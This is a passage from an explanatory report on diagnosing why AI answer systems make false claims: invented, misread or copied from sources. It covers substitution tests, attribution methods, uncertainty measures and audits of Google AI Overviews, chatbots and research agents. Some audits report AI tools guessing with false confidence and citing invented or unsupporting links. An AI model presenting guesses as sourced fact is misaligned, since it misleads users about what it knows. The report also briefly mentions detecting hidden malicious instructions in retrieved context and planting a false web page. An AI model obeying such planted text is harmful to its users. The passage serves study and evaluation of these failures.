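The simplest way to test whether an answer relied on page A is to remove the page and ask again, which requires control over the retrieved context. If the answer changes from 1987 to "I don't know", the original answer probably relied on page A, as long as repeated runs with the page still give 1987. If the answer stays at 1987, the result is ambiguous, because another retrieved page may give the same year or the model may have learned it in training.

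Changing the fact on a page is usually more informative than removing the page, because it gives the model an alternative answer as well as taking away the evidence for the original one. If you change 1987 to 1994 on page A and the answer becomes 1994, the model is reading the page. If the answer is still 1987 and no other passage has that year, the model is using its memory.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether six open models with up to 14 billion parameters took their claims from the retrieved passages or from memory. They picked a number, often a date, that was in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. Leaving aside unclear cases, the models kept the original number, which suggests it came from memory, for between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of claims. Within the Qwen family, the rate was lowest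 for the smallest model and highest for the largest. Most claims therefore came from the passages. But in the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89 to 100 percent of the claims that kept the original number still had a citation, although no passage contained that number any more. The researchers didn't limit the test to wrong answers, so these percentages don't estimate how many errors come from memory.

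Several things can fool the test:

- **A leftover copy of the fact.** At first, Abbas and colleagues edited the passages but not their titles. A model could read "2029" in the text and still find the right year in the title "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this roughly halved the measured rates.
- **An implausible change.** When the new date was 2 to 5 years off, Qwen2.5-7B kept the original 4.6 percent of the time. When it was 120 to 200 years off, the rate was 16.3 percent. A model that normally relies on a page may still reject an absurd date, so 1994 is a better replacement for 1987 than 1787 would be.
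- **A model that notices.** In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model reported the false number, gave the one it remembered, and objected that the source looked wrong. Newer models presumably notice more often, which would make their results harder to interpret.

To ask the question without sources, you only need a way to turn off search. If the model still answers 1987, that number is in its memory, but the original answer may not have used it. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but when the passages contained a false number, it followed them for 191 of those claims. The test is more useful when the model can't produce the number by itself. In those cases, Qwen2.5-7B stuck to the original number only 2.9 percent of the time, so memory was an unlikely source.

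Checking whether a source supports a claim can't replace these tests. The original passages support both remembered and copied claims, so even a perfect checker would pass both. Abbas and colleagues found that an entailment model did no better than chance at separating the two, and they attribute this to the nature of the task. That is only part of the explanation, because they ran the model on the edited passages, where a remembered number no longer matched the cited passage and a good checker should have detected the mismatch.

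It's equally risky to assume that a claim came from the model's memory because the cited source doesn't support it. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), an entry in a competition on answering scientific questions, reports a citation faithfulness score of 0.417 for GPT-5.5, compared with 0.758 for a system that corrects its citations. The team concluded that leading models had answered mostly from what they had learned in pre-training. That may be right, but some of the unsupported claims could be misreadings of a source or come from a supplied document that the model didn't cite.

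### Removing passages at random

Removing sources one at a time takes a separate run for each one, and it fails when two sources contain the same fact. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) instead removes random sets of sources and estimates each source's effect from the results.

They divide the context into *d* sources, usually sentences. For each run, *vᵢ* is 1 if source *i* stays in and 0 if it comes out, and *f(v)* is the probability that the model would write the same statement from what is left. They then fit a linear model:

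log[*f(v)* ÷ (1 − *f(v)*)] ≈ *b* + *w₁v₁* + *w₂v₂* + … + *w_d v_d*

The left side is the log-odds of the statement. It can take any value, which suits a linear model better than a probability between 0 and 1. Each weight *wᵢ* estimates how much source *i* raises the log-odds. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Removing the sentences one at a time would have taken 98 runs.

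To see how this deals with duplicates, suppose page D also says the bridge opened in 1987. The log-odds of "1987" are 4 if page A or page D is present and −4 if neither is. Removing either page alone changes nothing, so a test that removes one page at a time would miss both. When pages are removed at random, the log-odds are always 4 if page A is kept. If page A is removed, page D is still present half the time, so the log-odds average 0. Pages A and D therefore each get a weight of about 4 before the penalty shrinks the weights.

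The weights are most useful when combined with a check of whether the sources support the claim. If the source with the highest weight supports the false claim, the model probably repeated it faithfully. If that source doesn't support the claim, the model probably misread it. For the answer "1972", the check finds no source that supports this as the opening date, while ContextCite should give the most weight to the sentence about the council's approval. If no source has much weight, the claim probably came from the model's memory or a guess.

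ContextCite needs the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, which many commercial systems don't reveal. It works well when a source has a strong effect on the answer. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in the context, it ranked the hidden text as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time.

Removing sources to see whether a claim becomes less probable works badly when the fact is already in the model's memory. If the model has memorized the year 1987, removing every page that gives the year may hardly change its probability, even if the model copied it from page A. Abbas and colleagues used ContextCite to separate remembered claims from copied ones in Qwen2.5-7B and got an AUC of 0.507, no better than guessing. They had only 35 remembered claims, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to measure how much a source influences an answer, not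 where a claim came from. Still, low weights don't prove that a claim came from memory.

### Planted falsehoods and other models

An outsider can't edit the retrieved context but can publish a page containing a falsehood that appears nowhere else, as Osmanovic Thunström did with bixonimania, her invented eye disease. If an answer later includes the falsehood, it almost certainly came from that page, directly or through a copy. Copies are the main thing that can make this test misleading. The test can't explain an error that a user has already reported. It shows only that a claim on a web page can end up in an answer, and it leaves another false page on the web.

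Comparing models takes less work. If several models get the same passages and only one answers 1972, that model probably misread page B. If they all answer 1987, the passages are the likely cause. The models may also share a mistake from training, which may be why the chatbots endorsed the same Russian claims. Commercial chatbots are harder to compare because each one runs its own search, so their answers may differ because they found different pages.

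### Asking the same question many times

If a model is guessing, its answers may change from one attempt to the next, like the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measurement. They sample ten answers to a question and group the ones that mean the same thing, which they define as each implying the other. They then compute

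semantic entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the probability of each group. In the simplest version, *p* is just the group's share of the answers. Suppose ten answers about the bridge give 1983 four times, 1985 three times, 1981 twice and 1979 once. With natural logarithms, the entropy is −(0.4 log 0.4 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1), or about 1.28. If all ten give 1987, it is zero. Grouping by meaning prevents "It opened in 1987" and "1987" from counting as two different answers.

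Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for arbitrary false claims, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. An error that stays the same points to another cause, such as a misconception in the training data. Their method, semantic entropy, isn't meant to catch such errors. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording.

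Those tests gave the models no source passages, because models given passages made too few mistakes to study. In an answer system, an error that recurs when the question is repeated has more possible causes. If the model answers 1987 ten times, the year could come from page A or from memory, while 1972 ten times could mean it misread a source the same way each time. Even an invented year can recur if the model is much more likely to produce that guess than any other.

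Varying answers can mislead too. If one retrieved page gives 1987 and another gives 1978, the model may alternate between them without inventing anything. A live search may also return different pages each time. Answers can also appear to vary because of how they are grouped. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, their method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and flagged a confabulation. An investigator who can hold the context fixed should do so before sampling. If the answers still vary, and the retrieved passages contain only one candidate answer or none, guessing is the better explanation.

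*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) tested semantic entropy and similar measures of uncertainty with retrieved documents and found them unreliable guides to whether an answer was correct. It also set out five conditions that a good measure should meet, of which existing measures met only two. For example, if a model answers that Manchester United play at Wembley after reading a document that names Old Trafford, its measured uncertainty should rise. The conditions assume that the documents are true, so a measure that met all five would show more confidence after the model switched its answer to match page A, even though page A is wrong.

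### Retrieval failure or generation failure

The company that runs an answer system often needs to know first which part to repair. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of an insurance assistant that wrongly tells an officer that a policy covers damage from a burst geyser, or water heater. If the clause excluding such damage never reached the model, the problem is with the search or the documents, but if the clause did reach the model and the answer contradicted it, the problem is with the model or its instructions.

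Their rule combines faithfulness, which measures whether the retrieved passages support the answer, with context recall, which measures whether they contain what the answer needed. The last column below is an addition to the rule.

| Context recall | Faithfulness | Diagnosis under the rule | Possible error in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High or low | Retrieval failure | Any of the three |
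| Adequate | Low | Generation failure | Misreading or confabulation |
| Adequate | Adequate | The reference answer or the judge is wrong, so a person should check | Faithful repetition, if the claim really is false |

Darapaneni and colleagues tested the rule on 600 simulated wrong answers, each with a planted cause. The rule attributed 306 to retrieval and 260 to generation, left 34 undetermined, and matched the planted cause in 91 percent of cases. This shows that the rule works when the scores behave as the simulation assumes. In a real product, the scores come from judge models, which make mistakes, so 91 percent isn't an estimate of the rule's accuracy there.

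The rule also has no diagnosis for a false source. Suppose page A is the only retrieved page with an opening year, and that year is wrong. If adequate recall means that the passages contain the correct year, 1978, then recall is low and the diagnosis is retrieval failure. That is fair, but it hides the fact that the answer copied a mistake. If adequate recall means only that the passages contain an opening year, both scores are fine and the next step under the rule is to check the reference answer, which is correct. Either way, catching a faithfully repeated error requires checking page A against other evidence, such as a newspaper from the week the bridge opened.

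### The bridge, step by step

An operator who receives a complaint about the opening year could combine these tests as follows.

1. Establish the correct year from evidence outside the retrieved pages. The newspaper shows that the bridge opened in 1978.
2. Recover the passages that the model had, and look for the false year or anything it might distort.
3. Run the question several times with exactly those passages, to see whether the error is stable.
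4. Change the suspect year in every passage and title that contains it, and run the question again.
5. Run the question without any passages.
6. If no passage had 1978, find out whether the search missed it, ranked it too low or cut it out.

The results might look like this:

| False answer | In the passages? | After changing the year | With no passages | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Yes, on page A | Becomes 1994, like page A | No stable answer | Faithful repetition of page A |
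| 1987 | Yes, on page A | Stays 1987 | 1987 every time | Memory, with page A cited because it agrees |
| 1972 | Yes, as the year of approval on page B | Becomes 1969, like page B | No stable answer | Misreading of page B |
| 1983 | No | Nothing to change | Several different years | Confabulation |

The two answers of 1987 have the same wording and citation, so you can tell them apart only by the reruns. Real results will often be more mixed. For example, the model might answer 1994 in six of ten runs and 1987 in the other four, which would suggest that it draws on both the page and its memory.

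A wrong claim can also have more than one cause. The AI would have given the correct year instead of 1987 if page A had been right, and probably also if the search had found a page with 1978. The false page and the failed search both caused the error, but the operator can fix only the search.

### What the logs add

The second step depends on what the operator has recorded. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that ordinary monitoring might show that a request took 1.8 seconds and used 3,100 tokens, which doesn't help explain a false answer. They recommend recording each retrieved passage with its rank and score, the versions of the model and its instructions, and any stored information about the user that the system read. Some systems also save answers and reuse them for similar questions, so an operator should check whether the answer was written for someone else's earlier question, before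 a source page changed.

To protect privacy, a company can record which passage the system retrieved without copying its text, as long as the passage stays in a document collection the company controls. Web pages change or disappear, so a system that searches the web has to save the passages themselves if anyone is to repeat the test later. Even a complete log shows only what the model was given. To establish whether the model relied on a passage, investigators still have to rerun the same version of the model.

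Outsiders can see the answer, the links and the current versions of the cited pages. They can check whether those pages support the answer, repeat the question and, in some products, turn search off. They may also be able to give the same model a chosen set of passages through a developer interface, but this leaves out the product's own search and instructions. Outsiders can make a good case for misreading when a cited page contains an obvious origin for the error, such as 1972 for the approval. They can rarely show that a claim was invented, because the system may have used a page it didn't cite.

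Unlike other outsiders, the owner of page A can run a rough version of the substitution test on the real product by correcting 1987 to 1978 and asking the question before and after. The search index may take a while to pick up the correction, and other pages may change in the meantime.

### Agents that read their own notes

A research agent may search many times, take notes as it goes, and write its report from those notes. In this invented case, an agent misreads page B, notes that the bridge opened in 1972, and repeats the date in its report twenty steps later. The report matches the note, so a test that checks only the final step would trace the date to the note and miss the earlier misreading.

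Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, describe a similar problem in a conversation between an airline's agent and a customer. The agent said that the customer's travel insurance would provide a full refund. That claim was based on an earlier decision that the customer was eligible. The decision combined the customer's health reason for cancelling with an insurance entry in a booking record. A standard one-pass method attributed the claim mainly to a message confirming the cancellation, which contained nothing about insurance eligibility. Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse.

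The Tokengeist method works backwards from a claim, finding the earlier turns that most influenced it, then repeating this for each of those turns that the agent wrote. When it reaches a result from a search or another tool, it moves to the request that produced the result and traces where the request's details came from. It stops at text from the user or the system's instructions. Across four open models, Tokengeist found 82 to 94 percent of the original sources, compared with 11 to 38 percent for one-pass methods. Language models produced the benchmark's reference answers, with people reviewing samples and settling some disagreements, so the scores partly measure agreement with other models.

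Tokengeist needs only the transcript, so an investigator can use an open model to trace a conversation written by a closed one. The trace then reflects the open model's attention. It can show where the information was available, but the agent that wrote the answer may have relied on something else, including its memory.

In the bridge example, the investigator would trace the claim from the report to the note and from the note to page B, comparing each text with its source. The note says the bridge opened in 1972, but page B says the council approved it that year, so the error began with the note. If the agent had deleted page B from its transcript to save space, the trace would end at the note, and the misreading would look like an invention.

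## Which kind of error is most common: what the audits found

No large public audit has counted how many of an answer system's false claims are inventions, misreadings or copied errors. Auditors usually count claims that the cited pages don't support, or answers that disagree with an answer key. Neither count sorts false claims by cause. Two audits of Google's AI Overviews from early 2026 come closest to doing so. One records how claims fail to match their sources but doesn't check whether the claims are true. The other checks whether the main answer is true but doesn't show whether the cited pages support it.

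### Claims that no cited page contains

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, at Washington University in St. Louis, ran 55,393 trending searches on Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026, about half of them on sport. An AI overview appeared for 7,583 searches, or 13.7 percent, but for 65 percent of those phrased as questions. The researchers then checked 98,020 claims from the 7,491 overviews that had checkable claims and readable sources.

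The cited pages supported 89.0 percent of the claims. No cited page mentioned another 7.0 percent, a cited page contradicted 2.7 percent, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4 percent. Claims that no cited page mentioned outnumber contradicted ones by about 2.6 to 1, which at first sight suggests that most of the models' errors are inventions.

That ratio depends heavily on the social media and video pages that the researchers didn't read, which made up about 14 percent of the citations. Roughly 60 percent of the missing and contradicted claims were in overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all these claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0 to about 5.3 percent.

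This assumption is deliberately generous, and for contradicted claims it is too generous even by the audit's own rules. If one cited page contradicts a claim and a Facebook post supports it, the right label is Ambiguous, which still counts as unsupported. Clearing only the missing claims gives about 6.7 percent. It also removes the gap between the two kinds of failure, because about 2.7 percent of claims would still be missing from every cited page, the same share that a readable page contradicts. The real figures probably lie between these and the published ones, so missing claims may be more common than contradicted ones, but perhaps not by much.

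Weather searches caused a smaller distortion. In the Climate category, only 48 percent of claims had support, because most of the searches were for forecasts and the cited pages had changed by the time the crawler reached them. Searches about school closures caused the same problem in Jobs and Education, where support rises from 77 to 88 percent when those searches are excluded. The effect on the total is slight, since Climate had only 128 overviews.

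The human check upheld 98 of the 100 judge-model verdicts it covered, but the two mistakes matter more than that rate suggests. Both verdicts were too generous, one Clear and the other Vague. Clear claims make up 85 percent of the total, and the check covered only 20 of them. If one in 20 Clear claims had no support, the unsupported share would be about 15 percent instead of 11. But the claim wrongly rated Clear may have deserved a Vague, which would leave the 11 percent unchanged.

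The audit also scored the credibility of the cited websites from 0 to 1, using ratings by experts and the public. Cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. A different measure, based on links between news sites, showed no clear gap. Source quality was largely independent of whether the sources supported the claims, and the researchers conclude that better sources alone won't fix unsupported claims.

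That is a fair conclusion about whether sources support the claims, but source quality still matters, because the audit can't detect errors that an answer faithfully repeats from a bad source.

### Correct answers with unsupported details

The New York Times commissioned the other audit from the AI company Oumi, which tested Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of just over 4,000 short factual questions. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, the overviews were right 85 percent of the time in October 2025, when they used Gemini 2, and 91 percent in February 2026, when they used Gemini 3.

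Webb gives more detail for 1,609 of the February overviews, those whose links all led to text fragments Oumi could find. GPT-5 compared the answers with the answer key, and Oumi's model, HallOumi++, judged whether the fragments supported each claim. About 91 percent of the overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39 percent were correct and had support for everything else they included. A third of the 4,876 claims in these overviews had no support.

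Support seems to have got worse as accuracy improved, but there is less evidence for this because Oumi could compare both models' overviews on only 158 questions. The share of those overviews that were correct and fully supported fell from 52 to 38 percent. The Star reports that 37 percent of correct answers had incomplete support in October and 56 percent in February. Webb gives the same percentages as shares of all 158 overviews, including incorrect ones, which would make the rates among correct answers about 42 and 60 percent.

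The examples that journalists published include several kinds of error. One overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but it was 1986. Of the three pages it cited, one had no date, another was inexact, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both years. The overview seems to have repeated the wrong one. Another overview named the Neuse as the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, but the river to the west is the Little River. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Google had found the right tourism website, so it misread the source.

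Other cases are harder to classify. When asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's answer was that there was no record of his induction, but it linked to the organisation's website, which listed him. The model may have missed his name, or the system may have given it only part of the list of 165 people. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave the right age at death for Dick Drago, a former baseball pitcher, but the wrong date. That overview counts as correct because the question was about his age. The 91 percent therefore includes overviews that have a correct main answer but false details.

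### Google's objections

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the Oumi study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that its questions aren't what people search for, and that Oumi used one AI to grade another. Digital Today's *Google AI Overviews wrong 1 in 10* reports that Google uses something like SimpleQA Verified, a stricter set, for its own tests.

Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about three percentage points of each other. Those scores are for the models, not the overviews, but they suggest that mistakes in the answer key don't change the 91 percent figure much. Such mistakes can't affect the support figures, because Oumi didn't use the key to judge support.

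The complaint about the questions is stronger. Ortiz (2026) explains in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that OpenAI kept only questions that had made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate. The error rate is therefore for trivia chosen to be difficult, and may well be lower for ordinary searches. Maarten Sap, a language-processing researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this objection was "somewhat valid", but he defended testing overviews through the public search page because researchers usually have no more controlled way to access such products.

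Webb points out that everyone in the field, including Google, uses AI judges, and that people at Oumi checked a sample by hand. But the 25 overviews in the reported check of HallOumi++ all had correct answers, so the check gives little idea of how well the judge handles overviews with wrong answers, which are the ones that matter for tracing errors.

Google could settle much of this by publishing its own figures for AI Overviews. It has instead published a test of Gemini 3 on its own, in which the model gave incorrect information 28 percent of the time. Google says the overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results.

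Journalists also used the error rate to estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. They started from Google's five trillion searches a year and assumed that every search produces an overview. If overviews appeared as rarely as in the Washington University audit, the same calculation would give about 7 million an hour. This is also a rough guess, because it applies an error rate from hard trivia questions to a mixture of trending searches.

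### Why one audit found 11 percent and the other 33

The two audits tested the same product within a few weeks of each other, but Oumi's found three times as many unsupported claims as the other. The most obvious reason is that Oumi checked claims against little more than the linked fragments, while Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery checked them against whole pages.

The questions differed too. A trending search is usually about something many websites have just covered, but a SimpleQA question might ask for one obscure date, and the system may find only a few pages that mention it.

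The audits also divided the overviews into pieces of different sizes. Washington University's pipeline split each overview into about 13 single facts, while Oumi judged support sentence by sentence and had about three claims per overview. If each sentence contained three or four facts and 11 percent of facts lacked support at random, 30 to 37 percent of sentences would contain at least one unsupported fact, which is about what Oumi found. Unsupported facts tend to cluster, so the real effect is presumably smaller, but the difference in size could explain a good part of the gap.

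The judges also differed, with Washington University using a version of Grok 4.1 and Oumi using its own model. Two judges may disagree about loosely supported claims even when they see identical material. For this reason, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's answer system, used two judges. It notes that MiniCheck, a widely used judge, has a balanced accuracy of only 77.4 percent on a standard benchmark.

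Nobody has run both methods on the same set of overviews, so how much each cause contributes to the gap is unknown. The 11 percent figure is the better estimate of how often a patient reader who opens every link will fail to find a fact, while the 33 percent figure is closer to the failure rate for someone who follows a link and reads only the highlighted passage.

### Supported and unsupported claims in wrong answers

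Oumi's results can be arranged in a table that looks as if it should separate copied errors from invented ones. Each figure is a share of all 4,876 claims:

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in correct overviews | 63% | 29% |
| Claims in incorrect overviews | 4% | 4% |

In incorrect overviews, about half the claims lacked support, compared with just under a third in correct ones. One would expect this difference if inventions and misreadings caused many of the wrong answers. However, the bottom row does not show that half the errors were copied from sources and half were not.

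The table can't show whether a wrong overview repeated a bad source or invented a claim, because it doesn't identify the false claim. For example, two overviews could give the wrong year for the bridge that opened in 1978. The first reads, "The bridge opened in 1987. It replaced a ferry." Page A supports the false date, and nothing supports the ferry. The second reads, "The bridge opened in 1983. The council approved it in 1972." Nothing supports the false date, and page B supports the approval. Both overviews add one supported and one unsupported claim to the bottom row, even though the first repeats a bad source and the second invents a year.

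The totals don't narrow it down either. Four percent of 4,876 is about 195 claims, and there were 137 incorrect overviews. All 137 wrong answers could be among the supported claims, or all could be among the unsupported ones. Oumi could find out from its existing data by marking the sentence with the wrong answer in each of the 137 overviews and looking up that sentence's support label.

### Chatbots and research agents

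Results vary even more among audits of other products, partly because the audits measure different things. In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, by Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar, reports that more than 60 percent of the answers were wrong, with error rates ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3.

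The 60 percent is the error rate for identifying articles, not the share of ordinary answers that are false. The test is better evidence of how readily the tools guess. Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, and in those cases the sensible response was often to decline. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signalled doubt only 15 times and never declined. More than half the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken web addresses.

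Invented links look much less common in newer audits, though the tasks differ. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, found that only 1 to 2 percent of the links in answers from four companies' chatbots were hallucinated. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports a higher range of 3 to 13 percent. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on biomedical questions, about 35 of 4,863 citations (0.7 percent) had invented identifiers. But 15.9 percent of the citations with real identifiers led to a record that didn't support the claim. Checking only that the links work would miss nearly all of these problems.

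Research agents also often cite pages that don't support their claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write reports on up to 130 research questions. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of cited pages were on the right topic, but only 39 to 77 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The paper calls this last measure factual accuracy, but a false sentence counts as accurate if the cited page contains the same error.

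Citations supported claims less often when models searched more. When the researchers raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of its citations that passed fell from 79 to 17 percent. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80 to 58 percent. Onweller and colleagues think models confuse facts from different pages as they read more of them, which would be misreading. Their method may exaggerate the overall failure rate, because it assigns a link at the end of a passage to all the unlinked sentences before it. If the link was meant only for the last sentence, the others may fail unfairly.

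*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest range. It tested nine search tools and research agents on 303 questions, more than half of them about debates such as the future of fossil fuels. Among the research agents, the share of relevant statements that no listed source supported ran from 12.5 percent for GPT-5 to 97.5 percent for Perplexity.

There is some reason to doubt the Perplexity figure. Its reports averaged about six citations, and the judge accepted 58 percent of them as accurate, yet only one in 40 relevant statements had support from any source. Both results can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were for statements the judge considered irrelevant to the question. The judge's verdicts on support also had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators, in a check of 100.

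SourceCheckup, a 2025 test by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues, covered medical answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, says the test's main lesson is that valid links didn't guarantee full support for an answer, even when the model used retrieval. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite the test's result as 50 to 90 percent of statements "not fully supported". That phrase fits whole answers better than single statements, and the rate for whole answers is usually much higher.

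The table below compares these results. It leaves out the 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues because the products it tested are too old to be a good guide to current ones.

| Audit and product | What it judged | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery: AI Overviews, 2026 | Single facts, against full cited pages | 98,020 facts | 11.0% unsupported |
| Webb: AI Overviews, 2026 | Sentences, against cited fragments | 4,876 claims | 33% unsupported |
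| Webb: AI Overviews, 2026 | Main answers, against an answer key | 1,609 overviews | 9% wrong |
| Columbia Journalism Review: eight search tools, 2025 | Identification of a news article | 1,600 answers | Over 60% wrong |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues: research agents, 2025 | Relevant statements, against all listed sources | Relevant statements in answers to 303 questions | 12.5–97.5% unsupported |
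| SourceCheckup: medical answers, 2025 | Support from cited sources | Probably whole answers | 50–90% not fully supported |
| Onweller and colleagues: leading commercial models as research agents, 2026 | Sentences, against the page cited for each | Pairs of sentence and citation | 23–61% unsupported |
| *OpenBioRQ*: biomedical agents, 2026 | Claims, against the cited record | Citations with real identifiers | 15.9% unsupported |
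| Amani and colleagues: four chatbot companies, 2026 | Single facts, against all retrieved pages | All facts in answers | At least 15–20% unsupported |

Only two rows measure accuracy, and they cover short trivia answers and the details of news articles. The others measure whether sources support the statements in an answer, but their rules differ. A statement with the wrong link can pass in *DeepTRACE* if any other listed source supports it, but would fail in the test by Onweller and colleagues. It would therefore be a mistake to rank products by comparing rows.

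### Checking support and truth together

To count faithful repetitions, an audit has to find false claims that a source supports. Several studies check both truth and support but don't match the two results claim by claim. The EBU's journalists rated accuracy and sourcing for whole answers, and Alyukov and colleagues judged chatbots' verdicts on Russian claims but recorded links to only one network. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* mentions the DRACO benchmark, on which the best research agent scored 65 percent for citation quality and 68 percent for factual accuracy. Because these are separate averages, we can't tell from them how many of the well-cited claims were wrong.

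Amani and colleagues come closest to showing which kind of error is most common. They collected conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with logs of the pages each search returned, including those the answer didn't cite. They split the answers into individual claims and looked for support for each one in the cited pages, then in the uncited ones.

For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 percent of all claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. An auditor who opened only the cited pages might have thought these claims were invented. Google's system may behave differently, but this is a good reason not to treat the 7.0 percent of missing claims in AI Overviews as a count of invented claims.

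The researchers also had a language model rate the factuality of the claims on a five-point scale. These are the averages for ChatGPT:

| Where the claim had support | Average factuality score |
|---|---|
| The citation right after the claim | 3.47 |
| Another citation in the answer | 3.35 |
| A retrieved page that the answer didn't cite | 3.33 |
| No retrieved page | 2.84 |

Claims that no page supported scored lowest, which fits the view that a model working from memory often gets things wrong. Claims from uncited pages scored almost as well as claims from cited ones, so an audit that counts the uncited group with these unsupported claims is mixing two groups with quite different chances of being true.

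Even the best-supported claims averaged only 3.47 out of 5. Bad sources or an unreliable judge model could be part of the reason. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, to judge ChatGPT's answers. They also found that judge models' quality ratings of whole responses were within one point of people's ratings only 67 to 77 percent of the time, even though one point is a wide margin on a five-point scale.

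An average of 3.47 could also come from a few completely false claims among many true ones, or from many claims that are slightly off. If each claim were rated true or false, the same data could show how many of ChatGPT's false claims were supported by a source.

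## Which fix suits which error, and when a system should distrust its sources

Public audits don't sort false claims by cause, so a company can't use them to decide which error to fix first. The choice matters because many fixes work on only one kind of error, and some turn one error into another. The bridge in the example opened in 1978, but page A wrongly gives 1987, and page B gives only 1972, the year the council approved it. This table shows what each fix, if it worked perfectly, would do to three false answers and to the correct year recalled from memory.

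| Fix | Invented: 1983 | Misread: 1972 | Copied: 1987 | True, from memory: 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete claims the pages don't support | Deleted | Deleted | Stays | Deleted |
| Rewrite those claims to match the pages | Becomes 1987 | Becomes 1987 | Stays | Becomes 1987 |
| Require two independent pages | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |
| Find a reliable page and follow it | Becomes 1978 | Becomes 1978 | Becomes 1978 | Stays, now with support |

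Rewriting does the most damage here because it replaces a true answer with a false one, which the link to page A then appears to support.

### Deleting or rewriting unsupported claims

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, August 2026) compared ways of repairing an answer before anyone sees it. It used RAGTruth, the dataset in which people had marked the hallucinations. A detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers, which a program split into 7,926 claims. A language model estimated the probability that the source supported each claim, and any claim below 50 percent went to repair.

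They tried three repairs. The first deleted the claim. The second replaced it with the closest text from the source, or deleted it if that text failed a check. The third had a model rewrite the claim, with source text and then deletion as fallbacks. For example, one answer said that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both facts, while rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

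Three language models judged the results. One of them, Qwen, had also chosen which claims to repair, so the researchers added two judges from other model families. The last three columns show how far each repair cut the share of answers with a hallucination, in percentage points:

| Repair | Text kept | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 64% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
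| Replace with source text | 75% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewrite | 80% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, so deletion probably removes more unsupported material than rewriting. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Gemma flagged hallucinations in 97.7 percent of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean, so its scores could hardly show an improvement.

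The model that chose which claims to repair was also too strict. Of the 2,584 flagged claims that the researchers could match to the human annotations, only 1,035 were unsupported, so deletion removed about three sound claims for every two unsupported ones. The system also edited 83.5 percent of the clean answers. Lowering the cut-off from 50 to 10 percent would have helped only a little, since more than half the flagged claims would still have been sound.

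This measure also unfairly favors deletion, because an empty answer contains no hallucinations. But the amount of text kept doesn't measure quality either. In one restaurant review, the system replaced a claim about the ambience with a sentence about the menu, and this counted as text kept. Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't test which version readers would find more useful, and they don't recommend one. Deletion seems the safer choice for something like a drug dose, where a wrong detail can do more harm than a missing one, but losing a third of the text is a serious drawback in an ordinary summary.

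### Declining to answer

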